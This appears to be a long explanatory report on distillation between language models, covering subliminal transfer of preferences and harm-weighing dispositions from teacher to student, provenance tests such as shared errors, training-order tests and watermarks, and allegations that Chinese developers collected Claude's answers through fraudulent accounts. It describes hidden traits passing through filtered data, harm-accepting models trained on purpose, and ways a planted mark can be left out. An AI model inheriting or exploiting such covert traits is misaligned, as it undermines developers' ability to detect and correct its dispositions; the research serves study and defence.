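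These effects mostly depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably change the preferences of Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, could pass preferences to each other.

A theorem in the paper helps explain why. Suppose that teacher and student start from identical weights, and that the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta_T$ that makes it fonder of owls. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If its training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs, its first step is approximately

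$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where $J$ describes how the output changes with each weight and $\eta$ is the size of the step. How far the student moves in the teacher's direction is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. It nearly always moves at least slightly closer and becomes a little fonder of owls. This argument fails when the two models have different starting weights, because the same change to the weights has different effects in each. The theorem also covers only a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect.

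In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process inside the models. They calculated a vector from a model's activations with and without the animal prompt, using the same method as for a persona vector. Training on the numbers gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students no longer picked up the preference. Each model has its own version of the vector, and the one from OLMo-3 made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

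*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes developed preferences similar to their teacher's rather than identical. If the teacher prefers owls, a test that checks only for owls could therefore miss a student that had come to prefer a related animal.

### How fragile is the effect?

It is unclear how much of this happens in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, so a test with the wrong prompt could miss almost all of it. Qwen2.5 7B normally showed a preference for wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student model reached 50.4% with the system prompt used in its training, which identified it as Qwen, but only 12.9% with no system prompt.

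In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose the best learning rate for each adapter rank and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. This corrected Nief and colleagues' finding that it was strongest at intermediate ranks. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student all of whose weights were trained. Penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect.

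A larger number of different examples had the same effect. Full training needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter, but a company that trains on millions of another model's answers might have enough. LoRA is therefore not the cause, but results from small adapters may exaggerate what happens in full training, and the same caution applies to the self-naming experiments.

Some preferences do pass between model families, but usually through text with more meaning than a list of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B answered ordinary requests while favouring Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers filtered out mentions of each subject, but models from other families trained on the answers still became more positive about it. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in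 such answers, and that people and AI judges could often spot them. Different models could presumably learn from these traces because the traces mean much the same to all of them.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model trained on another model's faithful paraphrases can also pick up that model's preferences from the phrasing, even if the content contradicts them. Removing every sentence that mentions a trait from the training data may therefore not prevent the trained model from picking it up.

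### Conduct

The experiment most relevant to rival assistants uses different base models and ordinary, useful answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to make one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people and another less willing. Both versions and the original then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all their versions of the model could answer correctly, and trained smaller models on the answers.

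They tested the results with ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of some operation and makes it choose between its objective and avoiding a risk of harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm:

| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
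| IBM's Granite 4.1 8B as student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students' answers differed almost as much as their teachers' did. The gap between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions was 31 points for the teachers, 28 for the Qwen students and 23 for the Granite students. The students also improved on exam questions, so distillation passed on the disposition as well as the ability it is meant to transfer.

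Part of the signal came from a few ordinary words. The two teachers would have chosen different next words, such as "rather" or "outcome", at about 2% of positions in the answers. When the researchers left those positions out of training, the gap fell to 20 points for Qwen and 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other positions made little difference.

The effect persisted when another model paraphrased the answers, whereas the caveman rewriting had nearly eliminated the name effect in two models. These findings are compatible because the caveman rewriting changed the text far more. A paraphrase also leaves most of the evidence that a classifier uses to identify an author.

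Later safety training reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Before this training, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the original teacher, by 15 points for Qwen and 17 for Granite. After training on preferences between safer and less safe answers, the gaps were 13 and 7 points. A developer could therefore weaken an inherited disposition without knowing it was there, but might not remove it.

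The effect varied between teachers and tests. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the Granite students barely differed. The students showed no consistent pattern on two tests of compliance with harmful requests, but the two Qwen3 teachers refused such requests at similar rates and so had little difference to pass on. The students had learned how to weigh harm against an objective rather than to be cautious in general.

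Other behavioural traits can pass to the trained model. *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* describes work in which a base model trained on a teacher's answers picked up traits such as expressing negative emotion. Removing every example that mentioned a trait generally didn't stop the model from picking it up.

The evidence on how students carry out tasks is weaker. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming agent, was trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that the agent used all the kinds of action its teacher did, but in a less varied mix. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's particular ways of using tools, only slightly more than the 19.3% shared by its failed attempts. The software an agent runs in also limits its actions, so another model in the same software might have looked similar.

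### Which layers moved

The experiments changed different layers of resemblance under different conditions:

| Layer | Changed | Changed little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Llama, Gemma and Qwen students trained on other models' answers | No clear case |
| Name | OLMo-3-32B after answers from GPT-4o or Claude | OLMo-3-32B after answers from Gemini or DeepSeek; post-trained Nemotron models |
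| Favourites | Animals and trees, through number lists, with a shared base model | Animals, from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 |
| Values and opinions | Attitudes to subjects such as Catholicism, across model families | Qwen's positions on China |
| Conduct | Willingness to accept harm, across model families | Compliance with harmful requests |

The favourites row applies directly to fingerprints. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, Kimi and Claude have different base models, so a difference in their favourite numbers is weak evidence against distillation. Signals that a developer plants, such as a watermark in the teacher's text, can pass to students more predictably. The next section covers them.

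Differences in conduct are harder to predict. Qwen's stated views on Taiwan didn't change after training on 1,000 everyday answers, but Tang and Yen's student models weighed harm differently after training on a larger set of science and reasoning answers. The two experiments used different teachers, students and amounts of data, and measured different traits, so they can't show which of these differences mattered. If Anthropic's allegation is right and Moonshot trained Kimi on the answers it collected from Claude, *Imprinting* suggests that Kimi could have picked up some of Claude's dispositions along with its skills, even if Moonshot wanted only the skills.

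## How can inheritance be told from convergence?

The experiments in the previous section started with a known teacher and measured what its student picked up. Anyone investigating commercial assistants starts instead with two that are alike and tries to work out whether one learned from the other. Their likeness alone isn't enough to show this, because assistants with no known connection also share many habits.

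### Shared errors

Scholars who study manuscripts have long had the same problem. They try to work out which surviving copies of a handwritten book descend from which, often without having the original. Two copies that share the correct wording may have got it from the original by separate routes, so their agreement shows very little. A shared mistake is more informative. If twenty manuscripts of a chronicle give a king a reign of seven years and two others give him forty-seven, those two probably descend from a copy in which a scribe made that mistake.

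Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) explain in *Stemma*, named after the scholars' word for a family tree of manuscripts, that a shared variant is weaker evidence of inheritance if it could easily have arisen twice. For example, when two nearby lines end in the same word, scribes often skip from one to the other and leave out the text between them. Two scribes could easily do this independently, so a shared omission of this kind is weak evidence that their manuscripts are related.

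In language models, a shared feature is good evidence of copying if it is arbitrary (nothing about the task or the developers' aims favours it), rare among unrelated models, and hard to arrive at separately. A polite refusal to help build a bomb meets none of these conditions. So many models answer "serendipity" when told to pick a word that two models sharing that answer may well be unrelated, even though the choice looks arbitrary. Even invented details may not be rare, since several models came up with the same nonexistent Rust modules.

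### What a shared feature is worth

Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic. Let $I$ mean that the suspect model learned from the other model, $C$ that it didn't, and $M$ that it has some marker, such as an unusual phrase. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid M)}{P(C\mid M)} = \frac{P(M\mid I)}{P(M\mid C)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(C)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the marker is among students than among unrelated models. The second is the odds of copying, as estimated before anyone looked at the marker.

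Suppose that 5% of models learned from a particular teacher model, and that a marker appears in 60% of its students and 10% of unrelated models. Among 1,000 models, 30 of the 50 students have the marker, and so do 95 of the 950 unrelated models. A model with the marker therefore has only a 24% chance (30 in 125) of being a student, even though the marker is six times as common among students as among unrelated models.

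A second marker with the same rates, independent of the first, raises the probability to 65%. But markers are often not independent. If the first is a habit of putting headings in bold and the second is a habit of writing headings at all, any model with the first will also have the second. The likelihood ratio for the second marker has to take the first as given:

$$\frac{P(M_2\mid M_1, I)}{P(M_2\mid M_1, C)}$$

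When the second marker repeats the first, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 24%. A list of twenty resemblances between two assistants may therefore amount to only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

The result also depends on the 10%, which must be measured on suitable models. If the investigator measured it on old models, and 40% of recent unrelated models have the marker, the true probability of copying after one marker is only 7%. The starting 5% matters just as much. If the 10% is correct, someone who has seen account records and already puts the probability of copying at 50% will reach 86% after one marker. Two people can therefore agree about a test result and still reasonably disagree about whether copying took place.

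### Similarity between known relatives

One way to interpret a similarity score is to measure pairs of models whose relationship is public. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this in *TokenPrint* with 32 open-weight models. They gave each model 250 openings, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the 20 tokens it ranked as likeliest to come next, as read from a layer close to the output. The similarity of two lists $A$ and $B$ is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either:

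$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of 20 tokens that share ten score 10/30, or 0.33. Some overlap comes only from common words and shared vocabularies, so the researchers also compared lists from mismatched openings and subtracted that score.

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Model and the base it started from | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
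| Two sizes of model from one lineage | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one company | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared data but no weights were at least as similar as models that shared weights. The top two rows contain only three pairs each, but further tests support the result for shared data. Cerebras models were trained on the same public collection of text as the Pythia models in the top row, but they split text into tokens differently. They scored 0.35 against the Pythia models after subtraction, while the reference pairs in that comparison scored 0.15.

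The similarity also appears early in training, well before the models have learned the same facts. When two Pythia models had completed 0.7% of their training, they could answer about 2% of the factual questions, but their corrected similarity was already 0.25 because they had been trained on the same text.

Shared training data can therefore make a similarity test wrongly indicate that one model was derived from another. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with an existing method that counts how often two models continue a text in the same way. Pythia 1.4B matched a model fine-tuned from it 77.1% of the time, but it matched a separately trained Pythia model 79.8% of the time, because the two had learned from nearly the same text. Ten unrelated models from other developers matched it only 49–65% of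 the time. With those ten as the baseline, the test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two Pythia models, even though they were independent. The calculation was correct, but none of the baseline models had the same training data, so they couldn't show how much similarity shared data produces.

### Family trees

With enough pairs, researchers can arrange models in a tree. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method from population genetics. Biologists compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. Yax and colleagues treated each model as a population, each opening of a text as a gene, and the first four characters of the continuation as the variant. The similarity of two models is

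$$S = \frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

where $P_1(a\mid g)$ is how often the first model gives continuation $a$ to opening $g$. The distance between them is $-\log S$, and standard software turns a table of distances into a tree. With 128 openings and 32 samples of each, the method takes about 4,100 short queries per model.

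For five models derived from Mistral 7B, the tree matched their documented history exactly. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most families also formed their own branches. But Meta's OPT models, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although different organisations had built them. All had been trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models can therefore share a branch because they have a common ancestor or because they were trained on similar data.

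Chat services also complicate the comparison by inserting markers around the user's text, so the models no longer continue the same opening. Yax and colleagues therefore analysed those models separately. A tree also allows each model only one parent, while a real model can have several. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, started from Llama's weights and learned from the answers of DeepSeek's R1. In the rankings by Wu and colleagues, its nearest neighbours were two Llama models, at 0.32 and 0.29. The closest model with the same teacher scored 0.24, barely above the 0.22 for unrelated pairs. Manuscript scholars face the same problem when a scribe copied from two sources at once, which they call contamination.

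### Testing for shared mistakes

*Stemma* applies the shared-error principle directly. Zhang and colleagues began with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and chose 40 for each source model they wanted to trace. They kept questions that the source got wrong, that it answered the same way when they reordered the options, and on which it strongly preferred its wrong answer to the alternatives. They also ran an unrelated model on the same questions and discarded those where it often made the same mistake, because even unrelated models often choose the same wrong option.

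In one example, an assistant built from Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as Qwen2.5 7B on 32 of 40 random questions, and a separately trained Qwen3 model did so on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

The full test covered 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. The researchers measured how many related pairs they could detect while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. With random questions, they detected 14%. Using only questions that the source got wrong raised this to 44%, and removing unstable and widely shared mistakes raised it to 67%. With the best 40 of the remaining questions, they detected 88%. Every version used the same number of questions, so these gains strongly support the principle.

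A positive result is about 88 times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one, so it would raise a 5% starting probability that the pair is related to 82%. The 1% false positive rate is rougher than it looks, because it rests on only about seven positives among 672 unrelated pairs, which were drawn from just 56 models.

The method still worked when the researchers changed the system prompt, added retrieved documents, or told the model to answer as Stephen Hawking. It needs only text from the suspect model, but it requires the source model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for a closed model. The benchmark groups models by shared pretrained ancestor, so its results are evidence about shared weights and don't show how well the method would detect a student model that started from different weights.

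Published error rates may not carry over to new conditions. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for text that makes a source model slightly more likely to output one random word than another, then checked whether it had the same effect on a suspect model. They tested about 700 models derived from five base models and reported a high detection rate with almost no false alarms. On the *Stemma* benchmark, however, the same method scored 0.516 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

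Part of the difficulty there was that many suspects received the questions inside chat markers while the sources did not. When Zhang and colleagues removed the markers everywhere, Hu and colleagues' method improved only to 0.625. The score of the method that had wrongly linked the two Pythia models rose from 0.556 to 0.988, slightly above *Stemma*'s 0.965. *Stemma* still detected more related pairs at the 1% error rate, however.

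### The order of the training data

Developers normally put their training text in random order, which another team is very unlikely to reproduce by chance. A shared order is therefore stronger evidence of inheritance than a shared mistake, which two teams could make independently. A model remembers text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so it retains a faint trace of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this trace to test whether a suspect model comes from a particular training run.

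The developer of the original model takes a sample of its training texts $x_i$, each with its position $t_i$ in the shuffled order. It then measures how probable the suspect model finds each text and calculates

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the suspect, $\mu_0$ is an independent model and $\rho$ is a rank correlation. Dividing by $\mu_0$ corrects for texts that any model would find easy to predict. If the suspect has nothing to do with the training run, the order is random as far as it is concerned, and the expected correlation is zero. This holds even if the suspect learned from exactly the same texts in a different order, so shared data can't cause the kind of false alarm described above. The p-value is exact and needs no collection of reference pairs.

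The correlations are tiny, generally between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. The researchers tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo bases, and all but six gave p-values of about $10^{-8}$ or lower. The three clearest misses were small models whose further training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. Independent models gave p-values above 0.1. The test also revealed an error in Pythia's documentation, which listed a widely used version as trained on data without duplicates when it had almost certainly been trained on the data with duplicates ($p = 10^{-60}$).

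The suspect model's developer doesn't have to cooperate. If a service returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities by sampling, and Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a large test would cost about $180 at the 2025 price of one OpenAI model. But the tester needs the original model's training data and the order in which it was used, so usually only the original developer can run the test. The researchers propose that companies disclose the order of some harmless portion of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check a claim.

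The experiments also tested whether text could be traced without querying the model that produced it. For a very small model, 320 tokens were enough, but the method required retraining copies of the model on reshuffled data for comparison. A version that used less computation needed several hundred thousand tokens. Such tests could help show that a company is serving someone else's model. The experiments did not cover models trained only on the original model's answers.

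### Marks planted in advance

A developer who expects rivals to train on its answers can add an arbitrary feature to them, usually a watermark. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary randomly into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. The split changes with the context, so a reader sees no pattern. A model trained on enough of this text learns a faint preference for the same tokens.

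To test a suspect, the developer has it continue many texts and counts the green tokens. If green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the suspect chooses them with frequency $g > \gamma$ in $n$ distinct contexts, then a cautious p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10,000 contexts, a frequency of 51% gives an unconvincing p-value of 0.14, while 52% gives 0.0003. An unrelated model's output doesn't depend on the key, so ordinary convergence can't produce the result.

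Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. They used a stand-in for the student to predict which green tokens it would learn from most, and adjusted the teacher's score for token $t$ in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t\in S] - L)$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability the stand-in gives the token, $S$ is the set of green tokens and $L$ is their total probability. Unlikely tokens therefore get almost no push, whereas the older method pushes all green tokens equally.

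The researchers trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked answers from the same teacher. In the most realistic case, they saw only the student's text, and the student's architecture differed from the stand-in's. They detected 55% of the marked students and flagged none of the unmarked ones. With the plain watermark, they detected 24%. Because there were only 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

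A strong mark lowers the quality of the teacher's answers. In these tests, the teacher solved 67% of a set of school mathematics problems under a strong mark, compared with about 80% under a weaker one. Few companies would accept that loss for all their customers, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers sent to accounts suspected of copying. The signal also fades when the student is trained on a mix of marked and unmarked answers, as it would be if its developer drew on many sources.

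Detection rates depend heavily on the threshold. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test that detected 45% of 1,200 student models, spanning 24 architectures, at a threshold of 0.001. An earlier method detected 1.3%. In a further comparison of different teachers, the test detected at least 96% of each teacher's students at a threshold of 0.05. The strict threshold is more relevant to an accusation, because the loose one would also flag about 50 of every 1,000 innocent models.

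Watermarks of this kind are added while the model generates text, so someone who steals the weights can run them with ordinary software and leave the mark out. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a method that puts the mark in the weights instead. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The method trains a few secretly chosen experts to favour a secret list of tokens.

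At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, detection succeeded for 92.5% of text samples from the marked models, and for 79–81% after another model had learned from the marked model's answers. A positive result therefore can't distinguish stolen weights from training on outputs. A mark of either kind also has to be in place before the copying happens, so it can't resolve a dispute about answers collected before the model was marked.

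### Control students

When nobody planted a mark, it is best to compare the suspect model with controls that started from the same base model but had a different teacher. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's reasoning and others only on correct answers to the same problems. They then measured how well each copy predicted new reasoning by the Qwen model. A suspect that predicted this reasoning much better than the controls did had probably learned from the Qwen model. In their small study, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02.

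Controls are expensive to make. If a tester simply ranks a suspect against $m$ controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so a significance level of 0.02 requires at least 49 controls. Making that many is affordable for a model with three billion parameters. For a leading assistant, an outsider would lack the money, the base model and the training recipe needed to make a fair control.

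Leaving out the controls can hide a real effect. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models, including four students of R1, with DeepSeek-V3. They used V3 to represent R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, and recorded how often each model's first choice of next token matched V3's. The R1 students matched it 77–85% of the time, while two Qwen3 models and InternLM, which are not R1 students, matched it 85–86% of the time. As a group, the students did not differ significantly from the other models (p = 0.13).

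The Llama-based student matched V3 on 79% of openings, compared with 69% for the Llama model it started from, so training on R1's answers seems to have moved it ten points towards the teacher. This is only one pair of models, and training on any model's step-by-step reasoning might have caused part of the shift. Testing a copy of Llama trained on another teacher's reasoning would show how much.

The tests described so far need different kinds of access and detect different things:

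| Evidence | Needed from the suspect | Needed from elsewhere | Shared weights | Training on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated similarity | Weights or its likeliest next tokens | Pairs with a known history | Yes, but easily confused with shared data | Weakly |
| Family tree | Sampled continuations | Many other models | Yes, but easily confused with shared data | Not tested separately |
| Shared mistakes | Text answers | Source's token probabilities | Yes | Not tested separately |
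| Training order | Token probabilities or repeated samples | Source's training data, in order | Yes | Not tested |
| Marked answers | Text answers | Secret key, used in advance | No | Yes |
| Marked weights | Text | Secret key and marked model | Yes | Yes |
| Control students | Token probabilities | Newly trained controls | Not tested | Yes |

For assistants such as Claude and Kimi, usually only the company that made the supposed teacher can run the most reliable of these tests.

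### Changes between releases

Outsiders do have access to a developer's successive releases. If a developer's older model showed no particular likeness to a rival and its new one suddenly does, something must have changed in between. Other developers' models may have moved in the same direction over the same months, so the useful quantity is the difference between the two changes:

$$\Delta = (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})_{\text{suspect}} - (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})_{\text{others}}$$

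Suppose a classifier attributes 10% of the texts from a suspected developer's old model to a rival, and 45% of those from its new model, while the average for other developers rises from 10% to 20%. The suspected developer's share has risen 25 points more than the average. Comparing the rises removes any likeness that already existed and any trend that affected every developer.

The remaining 25 points could still have an innocent cause. A new release may have a new base model, a new supplier of training examples or a different reward, and any of these can change a model abruptly.

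Timing is more convincing when it is specific. For example, one version of the teacher may have an odd habit that its developer soon removes. If the suspect's next release has that habit, and models from before and after that period don't, a general trend is a poor explanation. A shift also counts for more if the investigator predicted it, perhaps from records showing when a company had collected the answers, because anyone who searches every pair of releases for a jump will eventually find one.

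### The nearest neighbour

Many informal accusations begin when someone compares a new model with dozens of others and finds the closest match. Some model will always be closest, even if the true source isn't on the list or there is no source.

Wu and colleagues tested this with five models distilled from R1 whose base models are public. The true base ranked first for only one of them and second for the other four. For the smallest distilled model, a model from the next Qwen generation ranked first. When the researchers removed the true base from the list, a model from the same developer still ranked first in all five cases. A ranking like this can therefore help identify the base model's developer, even when it doesn't identify the exact model.

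The chance of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, applied to a new model and 93 unrelated candidates, has about a 61% chance of flagging at least one if the errors are independent. Keeping the overall risk at 1% requires a threshold of about 0.0001 for each comparison. An investigator who names a single suspected teacher before looking at the data doesn't need this correction.

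The same problem arises with markers, because two assistants have thousands of measurable habits and anyone who searches through them will find some striking ones in common. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing their 40 questions before they query the suspect model. In a less formal comparison, one can choose the markers using half the data and check them on the other half.

### Who learned from whom

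Every similarity score used here stays the same if the two models are swapped. A score of 0.48 between models A and B could mean that B learned from A, that A learned from B, or that both learned from C. The family trees produced by Yax and colleagues' method have the same limitation because they have no root, and choosing one takes an extra step. When they repeated the Mistral analysis with computer code instead of mathematics, the branches were right but the software put the root at the wrong model. They drew their other trees without roots.

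Scholars of manuscripts look for evidence that shows which copy descends from which. If one copy lacks exactly the words that damp has destroyed in another, the first probably descends from the second, because missing words in one copy can't cause damp damage in the other. Planted marks and the order of training data can also show direction. Only the original developer had the key to the marks or shuffled the data, so a trace of either in another model points to that developer as the source. If the two models only share a mistake, comparing them doesn't show which had it first, so other evidence is needed to establish the direction.

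Dates can help tell inheritance from convergence, because a model can't learn from one that didn't yet exist. But release dates are an imperfect guide. Companies use their models internally before releasing them, and a model may finish training months before the public sees it. If two models were released within weeks of each other, the dates may not show whether one could have learned from the other.

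A common source is the hardest alternative to rule out. Two developers may have bought training examples from the same supplier, which may have produced them with a third company's assistant. Both models would then have inherited the same quirks from that assistant rather than from each other. Testing models from the supplier's other customers would help, but outsiders don't know who those customers are.

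### Inheritance at second hand

Inheritance and convergence, treated so far as alternatives, can overlap because assistants' answers are common on the web. A developer that gathers web text will train its model on Claude's and ChatGPT's answers without sending either a question. This is inheritance under the definition used here, because the model has learned from another model's outputs, but it is also convergence, because every developer that uses the web gets roughly the same text.

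The evidence doesn't always clearly separate inheritance from convergence. A green-token watermark shows that a student model was trained on watermarked text, but that text may have come from the web, where someone had posted it, rather than directly from the teacher model. A model can also be exposed to another model's output through a chain of models, as may have happened with Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5.

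It therefore helps to separate three questions. The first is whether a model's training included another assistant's text, which a test may show. The second is whether there was enough of that text to shape the model's behaviour. This is a matter of degree, and the best evidence is a comparison with other models that had access to the same web. The third is whether the developer collected the text deliberately, which depends on what people there intended. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) defines its problem as whether a model "is trained on another model's generations", which leaves open how those generations got into the training data.

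Amount and timing can still make one route more plausible than another. Assistant text that reaches a model through the web is usually a small part of a large, varied collection, and much of it comes from older versions of the assistant. A company that deliberately collects millions of answers can get them from the current version, on subjects it chooses, and use them in post-training, when most of an assistant's manner takes shape. A strong likeness to one recent version, concentrated in a few kinds of task, would therefore suggest deliberate collection more than a vague likeness to a famous family would. But someone else could have published a large set of those answers, and only records of who requested them and what went into training could rule that out.

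## Do models that call themselves Claude share Claude's character?

Models that call themselves Claude don't necessarily write or behave like Claude. Kimi K2.5 often called itself Claude, but the best detector still attributed its texts to its developer, Moonshot. The same detector attributed nearly all of the later Kimi K3's texts to Claude, although K3 had stopped calling itself Claude within days of its release. In tests of honesty, K3 behaved about as much like GPT as like Claude.

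### What a wrong name is worth

In the survey of 102 models described earlier, more than a third gave another model's name at least once. In a larger survey, researchers put short identity questions to 190 models, and about 60% did so. The second figure is probably higher because the researchers asked more questions. They collected 320 answers per model (eight questions in eight languages, five times each), while the first survey collected 56. If a model gives a wrong name with probability $q$ each time, the chance of at least one wrong name in $n$ answers is

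$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A model that gives a wrong name in 1% of its answers has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers and a 96% chance in 320. The median model in the larger survey gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers.

A single wrong name is therefore very weak evidence of copying. Suppose again that 5% of models learned from a particular teacher, and that 60% of unrelated models give a wrong name at least once in a survey of this size. Even if every model that learned from the teacher also did, finding a wrong name would raise the probability of copying only from 5% to 8%.

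A wrong name is more informative when a model gives it consistently. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common made up less than half of them. It probably never learned to identify itself. By contrast, 95–100% of the wrong names given by Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and Kimi K2.5 were Claude. K2.5 gave another model's name in 39% of its answers in the smaller survey.

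Such a consistent error suggests that text by or about Claude influenced these models, but it doesn't show how the text got into their training data. The fine-tuning experiments on self-naming showed that a model can start calling itself Claude after training on Claude's answers to everyday questions that never mention the name.

Whether a model gives a wrong name also depends on the language. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also called itself ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Chinese. Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Across all the models, errors were least common in English and most common in Japanese. One likely reason is that developers teach a model its name mainly in the languages they care about most, so in other languages it uses whatever name is common in its training data.

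Leading questions are even less reliable. When the researchers asked models "Are you X?" about ten real assistants, "Are you Qwen?" drew the most yes answers, followed by the same question about Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost no model answered yes for Mistral or Llama. A "yes" to "Are you Claude?" may therefore show only that the suggestion is plausible to the model.

### What Anthropic and US agencies allege

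The case that Moonshot and Zhipu trained on Claude's answers rests mainly on account records. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly.

In September Anthropic made larger allegations, against seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July to Zhipu. Anthropic said the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges, was linked to Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint.

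According to Anthropic, Zhipu also used Claude to judge its own models' answers and to filter training data. AI judges may favour answers like their own, so this could have made GLM respond more like Claude even without training on text Claude wrote.

US agencies have made similar claims. Desai and colleagues cite a September 2026 advisory by the National Security Agency and other agencies, which reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot got its Fable data from a reseller, since Anthropic says that some developers buy recorded conversations with Claude.

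Anthropic competes with these companies and has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its attributions. Even if the attributions are all correct, they don't show how much of Claude's manner passed to the other models along with its skills.

### Answers that Claude may have written itself

In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had relayed customers' conversations to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, mostly to Opus models. This relaying complicates every test of Kimi's outputs.

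Anthropic dates Moonshot's campaign to between May and July, and K3 came out on 16 July. Some users who asked K3 its name that month and got the answer "Claude" may therefore have been talking to Claude.

However, relaying can't explain all of K3's apparent memories of being Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher testing K3 at about the same time, wrote the first words of its answers and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. K3 then sometimes identified itself with strings such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Programmers use these dated labels to request a particular version of Claude, but Claude models don't use them to describe themselves, so the answers presumably came from K3's own weights.

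The labels are also a clue to K3's training data. Ordinary conversations with Claude wouldn't contain them, but records of API requests would, as would much public computer code. Greenblatt's finding is therefore consistent with training on collected records or on the web.

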